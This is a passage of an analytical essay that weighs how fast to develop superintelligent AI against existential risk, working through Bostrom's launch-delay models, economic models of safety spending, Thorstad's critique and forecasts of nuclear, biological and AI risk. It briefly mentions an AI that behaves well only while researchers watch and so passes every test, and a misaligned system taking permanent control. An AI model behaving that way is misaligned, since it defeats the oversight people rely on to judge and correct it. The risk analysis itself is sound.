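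The short delays depend heavily on treating everyone's death rate as a constant 2.5 percent. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year. The constant rate is three times as high because it spreads the deaths of old age evenly over people's remaining lives. Whether to wait one more year depends on how many people would die in that year. At 0.76 percent, a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year would justify waiting about 11 years, not 8 months. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.)

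The best date also differs from person to person. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year would gain life expectancy from an immediate launch at any risk below 48 percent. Healthy 20-year-olds already have the low death rate that Bostrom assumes people would have after a successful launch. If they care only about living longer, they have no reason to accept any risk until they begin to age.

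Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier launch dates. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch. It would instead favour a later one if people who have lived about 70 years have already had a full life and gain little from more. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

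### Discounting and risk aversion

Most of the promised 1,400 years lie far in the future, so their value depends on how much people care about distant benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 40 expected years of life are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent.

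Discounting also lengthens the delays. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. For a 50 percent risk that falls by only 1 percent a year, it rises from zero to 29 years.

The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people also want the better life to start soon. Bostrom calculates the best delay when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using a 3 percent discount rate. Making life after launch twice as good cuts that delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. But even if that life were infinitely good, people in this case should wait until the risk has fallen to about 34 percent, because a better life also makes it more important to improve the odds of getting it.

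Bostrom then allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He takes a typical degree of risk aversion from research in health economics. When he adds this to the 3 percent discount rate and the doubled quality of life, the best delay for an initial risk of 50 percent rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, which leaves a 21 percent risk at launch.

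This is fairly mild risk aversion. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip that would either kill them or double their future, but would accept one that could multiply it by about 2.6. Anyone who would refuse even the second bet should wait longer than these figures.

### Hurrying to capability, then pausing

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks progress will be uneven. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and general theory. Once a system is ready to launch, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

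In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before such a system exists. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The first 1.3 years of a pause therefore cut the risk by almost half.

The next table shows the best pause if the system already exists and the slower middle rate of 5 percent applies. Bostrom also considers what happens if ordinary mortality changes at that point. It might rise if nearly superintelligent systems help people make weapons or start wars, or fall if medicine learns to slow ageing.

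| Risk before the pause | Normal mortality | Mortality doubles | Mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 a year | The same fall, with a discount rate of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

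Several cells contain 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because safety progress slows down at these times in the model, and the best pause often ends exactly when progress slows. These figures therefore depend largely on the assumed lengths of the phases, for which nobody has data. More generally, a pause is most valuable when researchers are learning quickly.

The last two columns show how much the case for haste depends on ageing. If people could expect to live for centuries even without superintelligence, they could reasonably wait decades for a safer launch. Research on ageing could therefore reduce the risk from superintelligence by making people less desperate for it.

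Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the required capability and then be ready to pause before full deployment. To test the first half, he lets the decision-maker shorten the time before the system exists. In one scenario, the system would normally be 20 years away, with risk falling by 5 percent a year. If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, the best plan is to skip all 20 years, pause for 1.3 years and launch.

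That plan is good for people who might otherwise die in the next two decades, but it greatly increases the risk of extinction. The launch carries a 26 percent risk. If developers took the full 20 years and then paused for the optimal 11 months, the risk would be about 10 percent. Even with a background existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, the slower route has about half the total risk.

Developers who had the system ready sooner could pause for longer, but on these assumptions their risk would remain higher than on the slow route. If they paused until the date of the slow launch, the risk would still be about 15 percent. The burst of progress comes when the system is ready, so developing the system faster brings the burst forward but doesn't make it larger. The fast route also replaces 20 years of progress at 5 percent with mostly years at 2 percent.

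The second half of the advice is better supported, because time spent testing a finished system reduces the risk quickly in all of these scenarios, whichever kind of death people count.

### Launching when the tests look good

A fixed launch date doesn't account for what people learn along the way. In a further model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and that the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

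Even one test of this kind can be informative. Before any tests, the average risk is 50 percent. If researchers tested the system immediately, Bayes' rule would put their estimate at about 20 percent after a pass and about 80 percent after a failure. But the tests are poor at distinguishing moderate risks, since a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times out of ten.

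The best policy is to launch when the results are reassuring and keep working when they are not. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, this raises the average delay from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it cuts the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because people can launch sooner when the results are reassuring.

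In this model, a dangerous system is always more likely than a safe one to fail a test. But a system that behaved well only while researchers were watching would pass every time, and researchers would learn nothing from its passes. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Counting deaths and counting extinction

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and that this risk falls by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that the background existential hazard is 0.1 percent a year until a successful launch ends it, and that ordinary mortality is 2.5 percent a year, as in Bostrom's model. The best time to launch is then after 9.4 years for the life expectancy of people alive today, but after 37.7 years for the survival of humanity.

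| | After 9.4 years | After 19.6 years | After 37.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from the launch | 18.6% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Share of today's people who die of ordinary causes first | 21% | 39% | 61% |
| Average remaining life expectancy | 910 years | 819 years | 565 years |
| Total risk of existential catastrophe | 19.4% | 8.2% | 4.6% |

Waiting for the later date would cut the total existential risk by about three quarters, but 40 percent of the people alive today would die in the extra 28 years. Those deaths matter, and a calculation based only on extinction leaves them out.

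People alive today could cut the risk from the launch by two thirds by giving up a tenth of their life expectancy, as the middle column shows. The two aims therefore conflict less sharply than the extremes suggest, and anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations should wait considerably longer than the time in the first column.

The two ways of counting also differ on disasters that some people survive. In Bostrom's models, the risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction. He notes that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might leave some people alive, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than his figures for extinction. But a misaligned system taking permanent control of humanity's future would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived to the age of 1,400.

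### Objections to the personal calculation

Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. These objections apply to the models with delays as much as to the simple choice between now and never. He also rejects the caveat that the paper explores only one moral perspective, calling it "a kind of deniability clause" because Bostrom can disown the conclusions while policymakers read them as advice. In his view, researchers are responsible for which analyses they publish first, and the postponed analysis of existential risk may come too late.

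Bostrom states in the paper that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In reply to critics, he has said that a view that counts only existing people is not one he would endorse as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He has also pointed out that governments give far more weight to their current citizens than to people who might live thousands of years from now.

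Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, and his earlier work focused on future generations in the same way. But the comparison with governments supports a weaker conclusion than he needs, because governments may spend little on the distant future and still refuse a gamble that could end it. In the table above, even a small concern for future people changes the best date by ten years.

Old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström notes that this argument covers only people who are already alive. People in the distant future can't return the concern that living people have for them.

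In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that a chance of everyone dying is equivalent to the certain death of that share of people, which raises another objection. An 18.6 percent chance would be equivalent to about 1.5 billion deaths. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 1.5 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. But for anyone who cares about future generations, an 18.6 percent chance of killing everyone is worse, because if 1.5 billion people died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

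He has replied that the 97 percent figure is only about when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He has also argued that deliberately killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery that kills some people and spares others also produces very unequal outcomes, which some people think is bad in itself.

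These replies give reasons to object more strongly to the certain deaths than to the gamble. They don't show that the gamble is acceptable or address the point about descendants. The later models have the same problem because they also multiply the chance of catastrophe by the years that living people would lose.

### Pauses that go wrong

The waiting rule assumes that somebody can choose the date and people use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could fail. It might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when a pause would help. Work might move to less careful developers or hostile states. If a pause exempts national security, it might shift research from companies to the military.

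A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but it could happen if a single government or international body controlled the decision.

Computer chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause on AI systems. When the pause ended, developers could make one sudden leap instead of a series of smaller steps, with fewer chances to learn along the way. This is a serious concern, but the leap would have to add a lot of risk to cancel out the benefit of a well-used pause. In the first example above, ten years of preparation cut the step risk from 20 to 7.4 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the leap would have to multiply that 7.4 percent risk by 2.6 before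 the pause did more harm than good. If no one did safety work during the pause, the total risk would rise from 20 to 20.8 percent even without a leap.

Bostrom finds pauses by a leading developer relatively attractive, because they need no new enforcement system and end when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer, but it could also become permanent or drive the work into secrecy. A worldwide ban could keep the work from moving elsewhere if inspectors could verify it, but it would require a powerful enforcement system that might itself be misused. Bostrom says leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so they couldn't wait for years. But if safety progress is as fast at first as he assumes, a developer could use a 3.6-month lead to cut the risk by 30 percent.

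## Whether a safer world lies ahead

In Binder's model of waiting, a successful step makes humanity safe for good. The exposure argument also needs the hazard rate to fall toward zero in the end. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes 20 percent per century as an example of a pessimistic estimate of existential risk. At that level, the benefit of hurrying depends on how long the danger lasts:

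| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Chance at twice the speed, with the same yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 80% |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 33% |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| No end | 0 | 0 |

People who think today's risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, that future technology will probably be far more powerful than ours. The same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects a safer world has to explain why the trend would reverse, and economists have offered the most detailed explanation.

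### Why richer people might buy more safety

Some economists think pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. They call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. The existential risk Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that existential risk also rises and then falls with wealth. Poor people need most of what they can produce, so they accept dangerous technologies that raise their incomes. Rich people lose less by giving up some consumption for safety, and they have better lives to protect.

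Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this idea into a model with an imaginary planner who chooses for the whole of society. Technology at level A would allow people to consume A. The planner lets them consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

h = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. In the simulation, α is 1, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. β is 2, so halving x cuts the hazard by three quarters. If technology doubles and the planner spends the entire gain on safety, people consume as much as before and the hazard halves.

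This works only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, no amount of safety spending could lower the hazard while people kept their standard of living. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger, so the model doesn't establish that people can make advanced technology safe at an acceptable cost.

Whether the planner will give up enough consumption for safety depends on γ, Jones's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner gives up consumption until losing another 1 percent would hurt as much as the extra safety would help. The table shows what happens as people get richer.

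| γ | Value of 1% more consumption after consumption doubles | Hazard rate in the long run | Permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% higher | settles above zero | impossible |
| 1 | unchanged | falls toward zero, but too slowly | impossible |
| 1.5 | 29% lower | falls by a steady percentage each year | possible |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so the value of the future levels off. But the value of extra consumption keeps shrinking, and the planner keeps giving up more consumption for safety. The planner does this even while discounting the future by 2 percent a year, so the result doesn't require much concern for distant generations.

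Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5 and cite several studies of how people save, work and invest that support a value above 1. Applying those findings to how a civilisation would value its own survival is a large extrapolation.

In the simulation, the hazard rate peaks at about 0.18 percent a year and then takes nearly 150 years to halve. A century after the peak, people give up about 70 percent of what they could consume, yet still consume twice as much as they did at the peak. By comparison, governments today rarely spend even a tenth of national income on defence.

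The planner in this version spends nothing on existential safety until the hazard peaks, a feature Trammell and Aschenbrenner call potentially unappealing. They also try a version in which the first small sacrifices for safety are extremely effective. In that version, safety spending begins early and grows while the hazard is still rising, but the long-run results are the same.

In another version of the simulation, society adds independent safeguards to every dangerous activity, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The hazard then eventually falls by 1 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent in the main simulation. But real safeguards often fail together, for instance when they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

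Wealth gives the planner two reasons to welcome faster growth. People reach the safer years sooner, and the prospect of a richer future makes survival more valuable today, so the planner may spend more on safety even before the growth arrives. Neither reason counts against regulation, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

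### When the planner responds to haste

A planner who responds to danger also changes the effect of speed on step risk. Without a response, going faster raises the total risk of a series of steps whenever the speed exponent ζ is above 1. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, going slightly faster raises the total only if ζ is above

1 + β/(γ − 1)

which is 1 + 2/0.5 = 5 with the simulation's parameters.

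Suppose ζ is 2 and development goes twice as fast. The hazard rate would quadruple if nothing else changed. The planner responds by cutting consumption 43 percent, which removes two thirds of that hazard. The rate ends up about 1.3 times as high as before but lasts half as long, so the total hazard falls by about a third.

| Speed exponent ζ | Total step risk at double speed, no response | Total step risk at double speed, planner responds |
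|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | falls by 43% |
| 2 | doubles | falls by 34% |
| 4 | 8 times as high | falls by 13% |
| 5 | 16 times as high | unchanged |
| 6 | 32 times as high | rises by 15% |

A real society would have to cut consumption by 43 percent to match this, and few governments would do that in response to faster research. A 10 percent cut would remove only a fifth of the hazard, and with ζ at 2, the total risk would then rise by about 60 percent.

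The higher threshold also doesn't apply yet in the simulation, because the planner doesn't start spending for another 25 years. Until then, going slightly faster raises step risk whenever ζ is above 1. The formula covers brief accelerations. A longer one changes how valuable the future looks to the planner, which could strengthen or weaken the response.

A higher γ lowers the threshold, to 3 if γ is 2 and to 2 if γ is 3. Although a high γ makes rich people care about safety, it also makes each further cut in consumption more painful, so the planner responds less to a sudden rise in danger.

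Even a threshold of 5 may matter less than it seems. In this model, permanent survival with growing consumption requires α + ζ < β, and β is 2 here. With an exponent close to 5, permanent survival would be possible only if α were below about −3, meaning that later technologies were inherently much safer than earlier ones.

The result also depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Faster development shortens the time society has to fund these measures, so the planner can fund better protection.

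If each experiment needs its own equipment instead, the planner has to pay for several sets at once. This is harder than paying for one set at a time, so the planner might buy less protection for each experiment. Speeding up could then raise the total risk even when ζ is 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared protection, and conclude only that a planner's response can change the threshold.

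### Thorstad's case against the time of perils

Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. Many people who make that claim also think the risk is very high today. He argues that these two beliefs are compatible only if the danger will soon end, because protecting people from one threat achieves little if another is likely to kill them soon afterwards.

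Thorstad measures the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, in centuries of human life. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century. The cut is therefore worth a lot only if a safer world is both close and very safe. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a world and finds none of them convincing.

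The oldest reason to expect a safer world is Carl Sagan's idea that humanity will become wiser. Toby Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer says much about why this should happen or how far it would reduce the risk. He accepts that countries might cooperate more, but doubts this would be enough. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people united with the rest of the world, existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to its government, an increase he considers far too small.

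Thorstad calls the wealth argument one of the best, but he raises several objections to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. One is that its model attributes the danger to producing consumer goods. This fits climate change, but people who are pessimistic about existential risk worry more about AI and engineered pathogens. Those dangers grow with knowledge and technology, so a society could learn how to make a deadlier virus even while consuming less.

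He also doubts that moving workers and scientists into safety work would always help. People can't stop a large asteroid with today's technology, however many work on it. They could develop ways to deflect asteroids, but the same methods could push an asteroid toward the Earth. Ord and others consider that the greater danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad criticised an earlier draft and that their current model is robust to the criticism. They do answer his point about consumption. In the new model, technology itself raises the hazard, even if people consume no more than before, and the planner can restrict its use.

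The reply is weaker on safety technology. The model's assumption that β is larger than α implies that sacrifices can outpace the danger, and Thorstad doubts something close to this. But the assumption doesn't require every safety project to succeed. Asteroid deflection might be a bad investment while vaccines and disease monitoring are good ones.

The third reason is that humanity might settle other planets. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, so settlements could protect people from natural disasters. But Thorstad notes that pessimists attribute nearly all the risk to human activity. A pathogen that killed everyone on Earth might travel to Mars with passengers, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth would probably extend its control to other planets.

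Settlements around distant stars would be safer, because even a signal would take years to travel between them. People could use that time to prepare for a danger spreading from elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this but expects such settlements to take many millennia to establish. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent per century, humanity's chance of lasting even two millennia is about 1 percent.

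Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. This omission is significant because many people who expect the danger to end soon expect AI to end it. His criticisms leave the time of perils hypothesis without secure support, but they don't show that risk will stay high.

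### Governments that do not act like the planner

Thorstad's last objection to the wealth argument is that real societies may not spend their resources as the planner would. Safety is a global public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so each country would rather let others pay. Politicians facing an election also have little reason to pay for benefits that come much later.

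In an extension of the simulation, twenty equal countries each decide how much to spend on safety, counting only the benefit to their own citizens. Each bears the full cost of its spending but receives a twentieth of the benefit. With the other parameters unchanged, the countries begin spending about 110 years later than the planner would. The hazard peaks at about 1.6 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent, and the chance of permanent survival falls from 65 percent to about 2 percent.

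If this model were right, the factor of twenty that Thorstad dismisses would therefore be decisive. If countries learned to act as one, they would regain nearly all of the lost chance of survival, although getting them to do so might be the hardest part.

In this case, poor cooperation among the twenty countries makes the future much more dangerous, but acceleration would still lower total risk because the countries would pass through the same hazards sooner. A ten-year leap today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.7 under the planner.

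Rivalry is a more serious problem. Readers of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quoted a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that fear of falling behind can drive states to spend on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". A planner acting for all of humanity would have no reason to build nuclear weapons for one half to use against the other, but a state that fears conquest does have a reason to build them, and growth gives it more money to act on that fear.

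If rivalry kept every country from ever restraining its technology, x would stay at 1 and the hazard would rise by 2 percent a year along with technology. The cumulative hazard would reach 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, after about 150 years. If technology grew twice as fast, it would reach 1 after about 90 years. Catastrophe would eventually be certain at either rate, but faster growth would bring it sooner.

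Governments also neglect safety measures that would be worthwhile for their own citizens. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on these measures, even without counting the benefits to distant generations. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower that decade's 1.85 percent risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

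If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 American lives on average. Even if the United States paid the full cost and counted only American lives, it would spend about $1.2 million per life saved. Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life implies that 40 years are worth about $10 million. If the estimate is anywhere near right, other countries and indifference to the distant future can't be the only reasons this money isn't spent.

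Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same estimate to calculate β. The spending would take about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption and remove at least 5 percent of the risk, which implies a β of about 87, compared with 2 in the simulation. They conclude only that safety spending has diminishing returns. But a planner who could remove that much risk for so little money would already be spending heavily, so the estimate also suggests that real policy is far from the planner's.

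"Can Speeding Up Progress Reduce the Risk of Catastrophe?" concedes that bad policy could weaken or even reverse its result. But it argues that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the extra safety that wealth brings. Governments don't have to behave well today, as long as they eventually respond to danger as the planner would. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that governments spend too little, but a less convincing one to the problem of rivalry, which can persist indefinitely.

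If policy is poor, improving it directly may do more good than waiting for people to get richer. In the long run of the simulation, making society 10 percent richer lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent, while reducing the planner's discount rate by a tenth lowers it by about 8 percent. In the discussion of his 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner agreed that it "could definitely be the case" that more investment in safety would currently do much more good than faster growth. But he added that even slightly faster growth for a year would leave people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety, forever after.

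The 2019 model has no machinery or buildings, and its people live forever, but more realistic versions would probably give similar results. A more important weakness of these models is that α and β never change. If safety tools are weak now but become powerful later, β might be below α today and above it in a century. Researchers who measured both correctly today would then wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. The opposite mistake is equally possible if some future technology turns out to be much harder to control than anything so far.

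The strongest part of the argument is that richer people have reason to spend a larger share of their income on survival. Whether that spending can keep up with new dangers depends on which technologies people invent and in what order, and a formula with two fixed exponents can't predict that.

### Spending and arsenals so far

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes models in which societies give safety a higher priority as they get richer, and presents them as consistent with data. American health care spending fits this pattern, having risen from about 5 percent of national income in 1960 to more than 17 percent today. Higher prices and an ageing population explain part of the rise, but a rise is also what one would expect if extra consumption loses value faster than extra years of life as people get richer.

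However, people who pay for health care mostly buy protection for themselves and their families. Existential safety protects everyone, including those who refuse to pay, so rising health spending is better evidence of what people want than of what governments will do.

Spending aimed specifically at existential risk has also risen, but from almost nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that three centuries ago people barely had the idea of a human-made existential catastrophe. They cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year on preventing one. That is about $1 for every $700,000 of consumption, and 1/400 of the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose.

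Trammell and Aschenbrenner think total safety spending is much higher than Ord's estimate, because the estimate omits the cost of regulation and many measures against smaller disasters that also reduce existential risk. If they are right, the low figure is weaker evidence of how much people neglect safety. It is also harder to tell whether safety spending has grown faster than incomes, because nobody has a good historical record of the broader total.

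Thorstad reports that hardly anyone expects rising wealth alone to prevent irresponsible levels of environmental damage, although it may prevent the most extreme warming. Countries could therefore follow a Kuznets curve and still act too late to avoid great harm. With existential risk, they might not survive long enough to reach the safer part of the curve.

At first glance, the number of nuclear warheads seems to have followed a Kuznets curve as the world became much richer. It grew from a few hundred around 1950 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, then fell to the 12,187 that SIPRI counted at the start of 2026.

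But politics explains the timing better than income does. The largest nuclear cuts came as the Cold War ended, and Russia made many of its cuts during the 1990s, while its economy was shrinking. China's arsenal has more than doubled over the past decade as its people have grown richer. The treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons has expired, although both countries are richer than when they signed it in 2010.

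The number of warheads is also a poor measure of the hazard rate. A few hundred missiles on high alert during a crisis may be more dangerous than thousands of bombs in storage. Still, the record fits Shulman's objection better than the planner's steady response to wealth, because countries disarmed when they felt less threatened by each other and began to rearm when that changed.

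## Estimates of how much each kind of danger contributes

Counts of warheads can't give a hazard rate, so estimating one requires judgement. The best-known judgements are in *The Precipice* (2020), where Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses his figures one by one and describes them as far more comprehensive than any other set known at the time.

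| Source of danger | Ord's estimate for the century | In percent | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | state |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | state |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | mainly state |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | mainly state |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | mainly state |
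| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | doubtful |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | doubtful |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2% | doubtful |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | mainly step |

The last column is not Ord's. (His separate figures add up to 19 percent instead of 16.7, partly because he rounds them and partly because only one catastrophe can come first.)

The top five rows total 0.32 percent for the century, or about 0.003 percent a year. If all three doubtful rows were state risks too, the total would be about 9 percent, or 0.09 percent a year. Clancy gets a similar figure, 0.08 percent a year, by spreading all of Ord's non-AI risk evenly over time. The background hazard of 0.1 percent a year used in many of the earlier examples therefore fits Ord's estimates only if nearly everything except AI is a state risk.

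Engineered pandemics are hard to classify because biotechnology carries both kinds of risk, and nobody can classify the unforeseen dangers. Ord's "other" row includes nanotechnology, oppressive regimes that never end, hostile aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. The experiments are a step risk and the aliens are a state risk, but he gives no separate figures for them.

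Even the AI row may mix different kinds of risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that "unaligned AI" could mean a system that seizes power, one that makes a catastrophic mistake, or one that serves a tyrant. It could also include systems that make nuclear war more likely. Misuse and instability can continue for decades after the first powerful system arrives, so the part of the 10 percent that comes from them would be state risk.

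War is also hard to sort, because great-power rivalry is an ongoing condition but much of its danger comes from making steps riskier. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord says he thinks the possibility of war between great powers raises the century's existential risk by more than one percentage point. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, so most of it must come through the dangers in other rows, for instance because rivals rush to build new weapons.

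Ord's figures are also totals for a century, and most of the danger comes from technologies that don't exist yet. If all development stopped today, the AI risk would mostly disappear, and so would much of the doubtful risk. Without any of the risk from AI, "unforeseen" and "other", the total for the century is between 0.3 and 3.7 percent, depending on how much of the danger from engineered pandemics already exists.

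### Newer forecasts

Forecasters have since put numbers on nuclear, biological and AI disasters, but most of these disasters would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (experts), 1% (superforecasters) |
| A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, per year | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reaches set benchmarks (experts) |
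| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress (experts) |
| Any cause kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 15% with rapid AI progress (experts) |

The nuclear figures come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives the medians. Spread evenly over the years, they come to about 0.24 percent a year for the specialists and 0.05 percent for the superforecasters. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century would fit the specialists' rate if about one such war in 200 ended in existential catastrophe, or the superforecasters' rate if about one in 50 did.

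In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, slides for a September talk, Bunn (2026) warns that even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over the long term. Over a century, it comes to 9.5 percent. But using the chance of nuclear war as the background hazard would assume that every nuclear war ends humanity's prospects.

The danger is also not spread evenly over time. Bunn cites Kennedy's guess of a one-in-three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and an American estimate from 2022 of a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's forces threatened Crimea. If most of the danger comes in a few crises, progress that shortens the nuclear age by ten calm years reduces the risk very little.

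The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about biological risk in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that the experts expected the annual risk to rise fivefold if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. AI systems have since matched such teams. The forecast describes a state risk that jumps when technology reaches a new level, which suggests that AI can raise other hazards well before it is powerful enough to end them.

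The AI forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked an expert panel in May and June 2026 about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Both optimists and pessimists explained this by saying that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

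The fivefold difference combines the effect of faster progress with the effect of more progress, because the slow world might reach the same level of AI much later, or not at all by 2100. It therefore can't provide a value for the speed exponent ζ.

The same survey suggests that experts don't expect rapid AI progress to remove most other dangers. In the rapid scenario, they put the risk from all causes at 15 percent and the risk from AI at 10 percent, which leaves 5 percent for everything else. In the slow scenario, they put the risk from AI at 2 percent and attributed about 30 percent of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of about 7 percent, which again leaves about 5 percent for everything else. Medians don't strictly combine this way, but if experts expected rapid progress to remove most other dangers, the remainder should have been clearly smaller in the rapid scenario.

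A commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet ranked 17 threats to health up to 2100 and placed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) describes the report as a three-year effort. The commission measured years of healthy life lost, so its ranking doesn't show how likely each threat is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that the commission counted bioweapons made with AI under AI. Ord's table has a separate row for engineered pandemics, so the same attack could fall under different headings in the two lists.

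### A break-even sum

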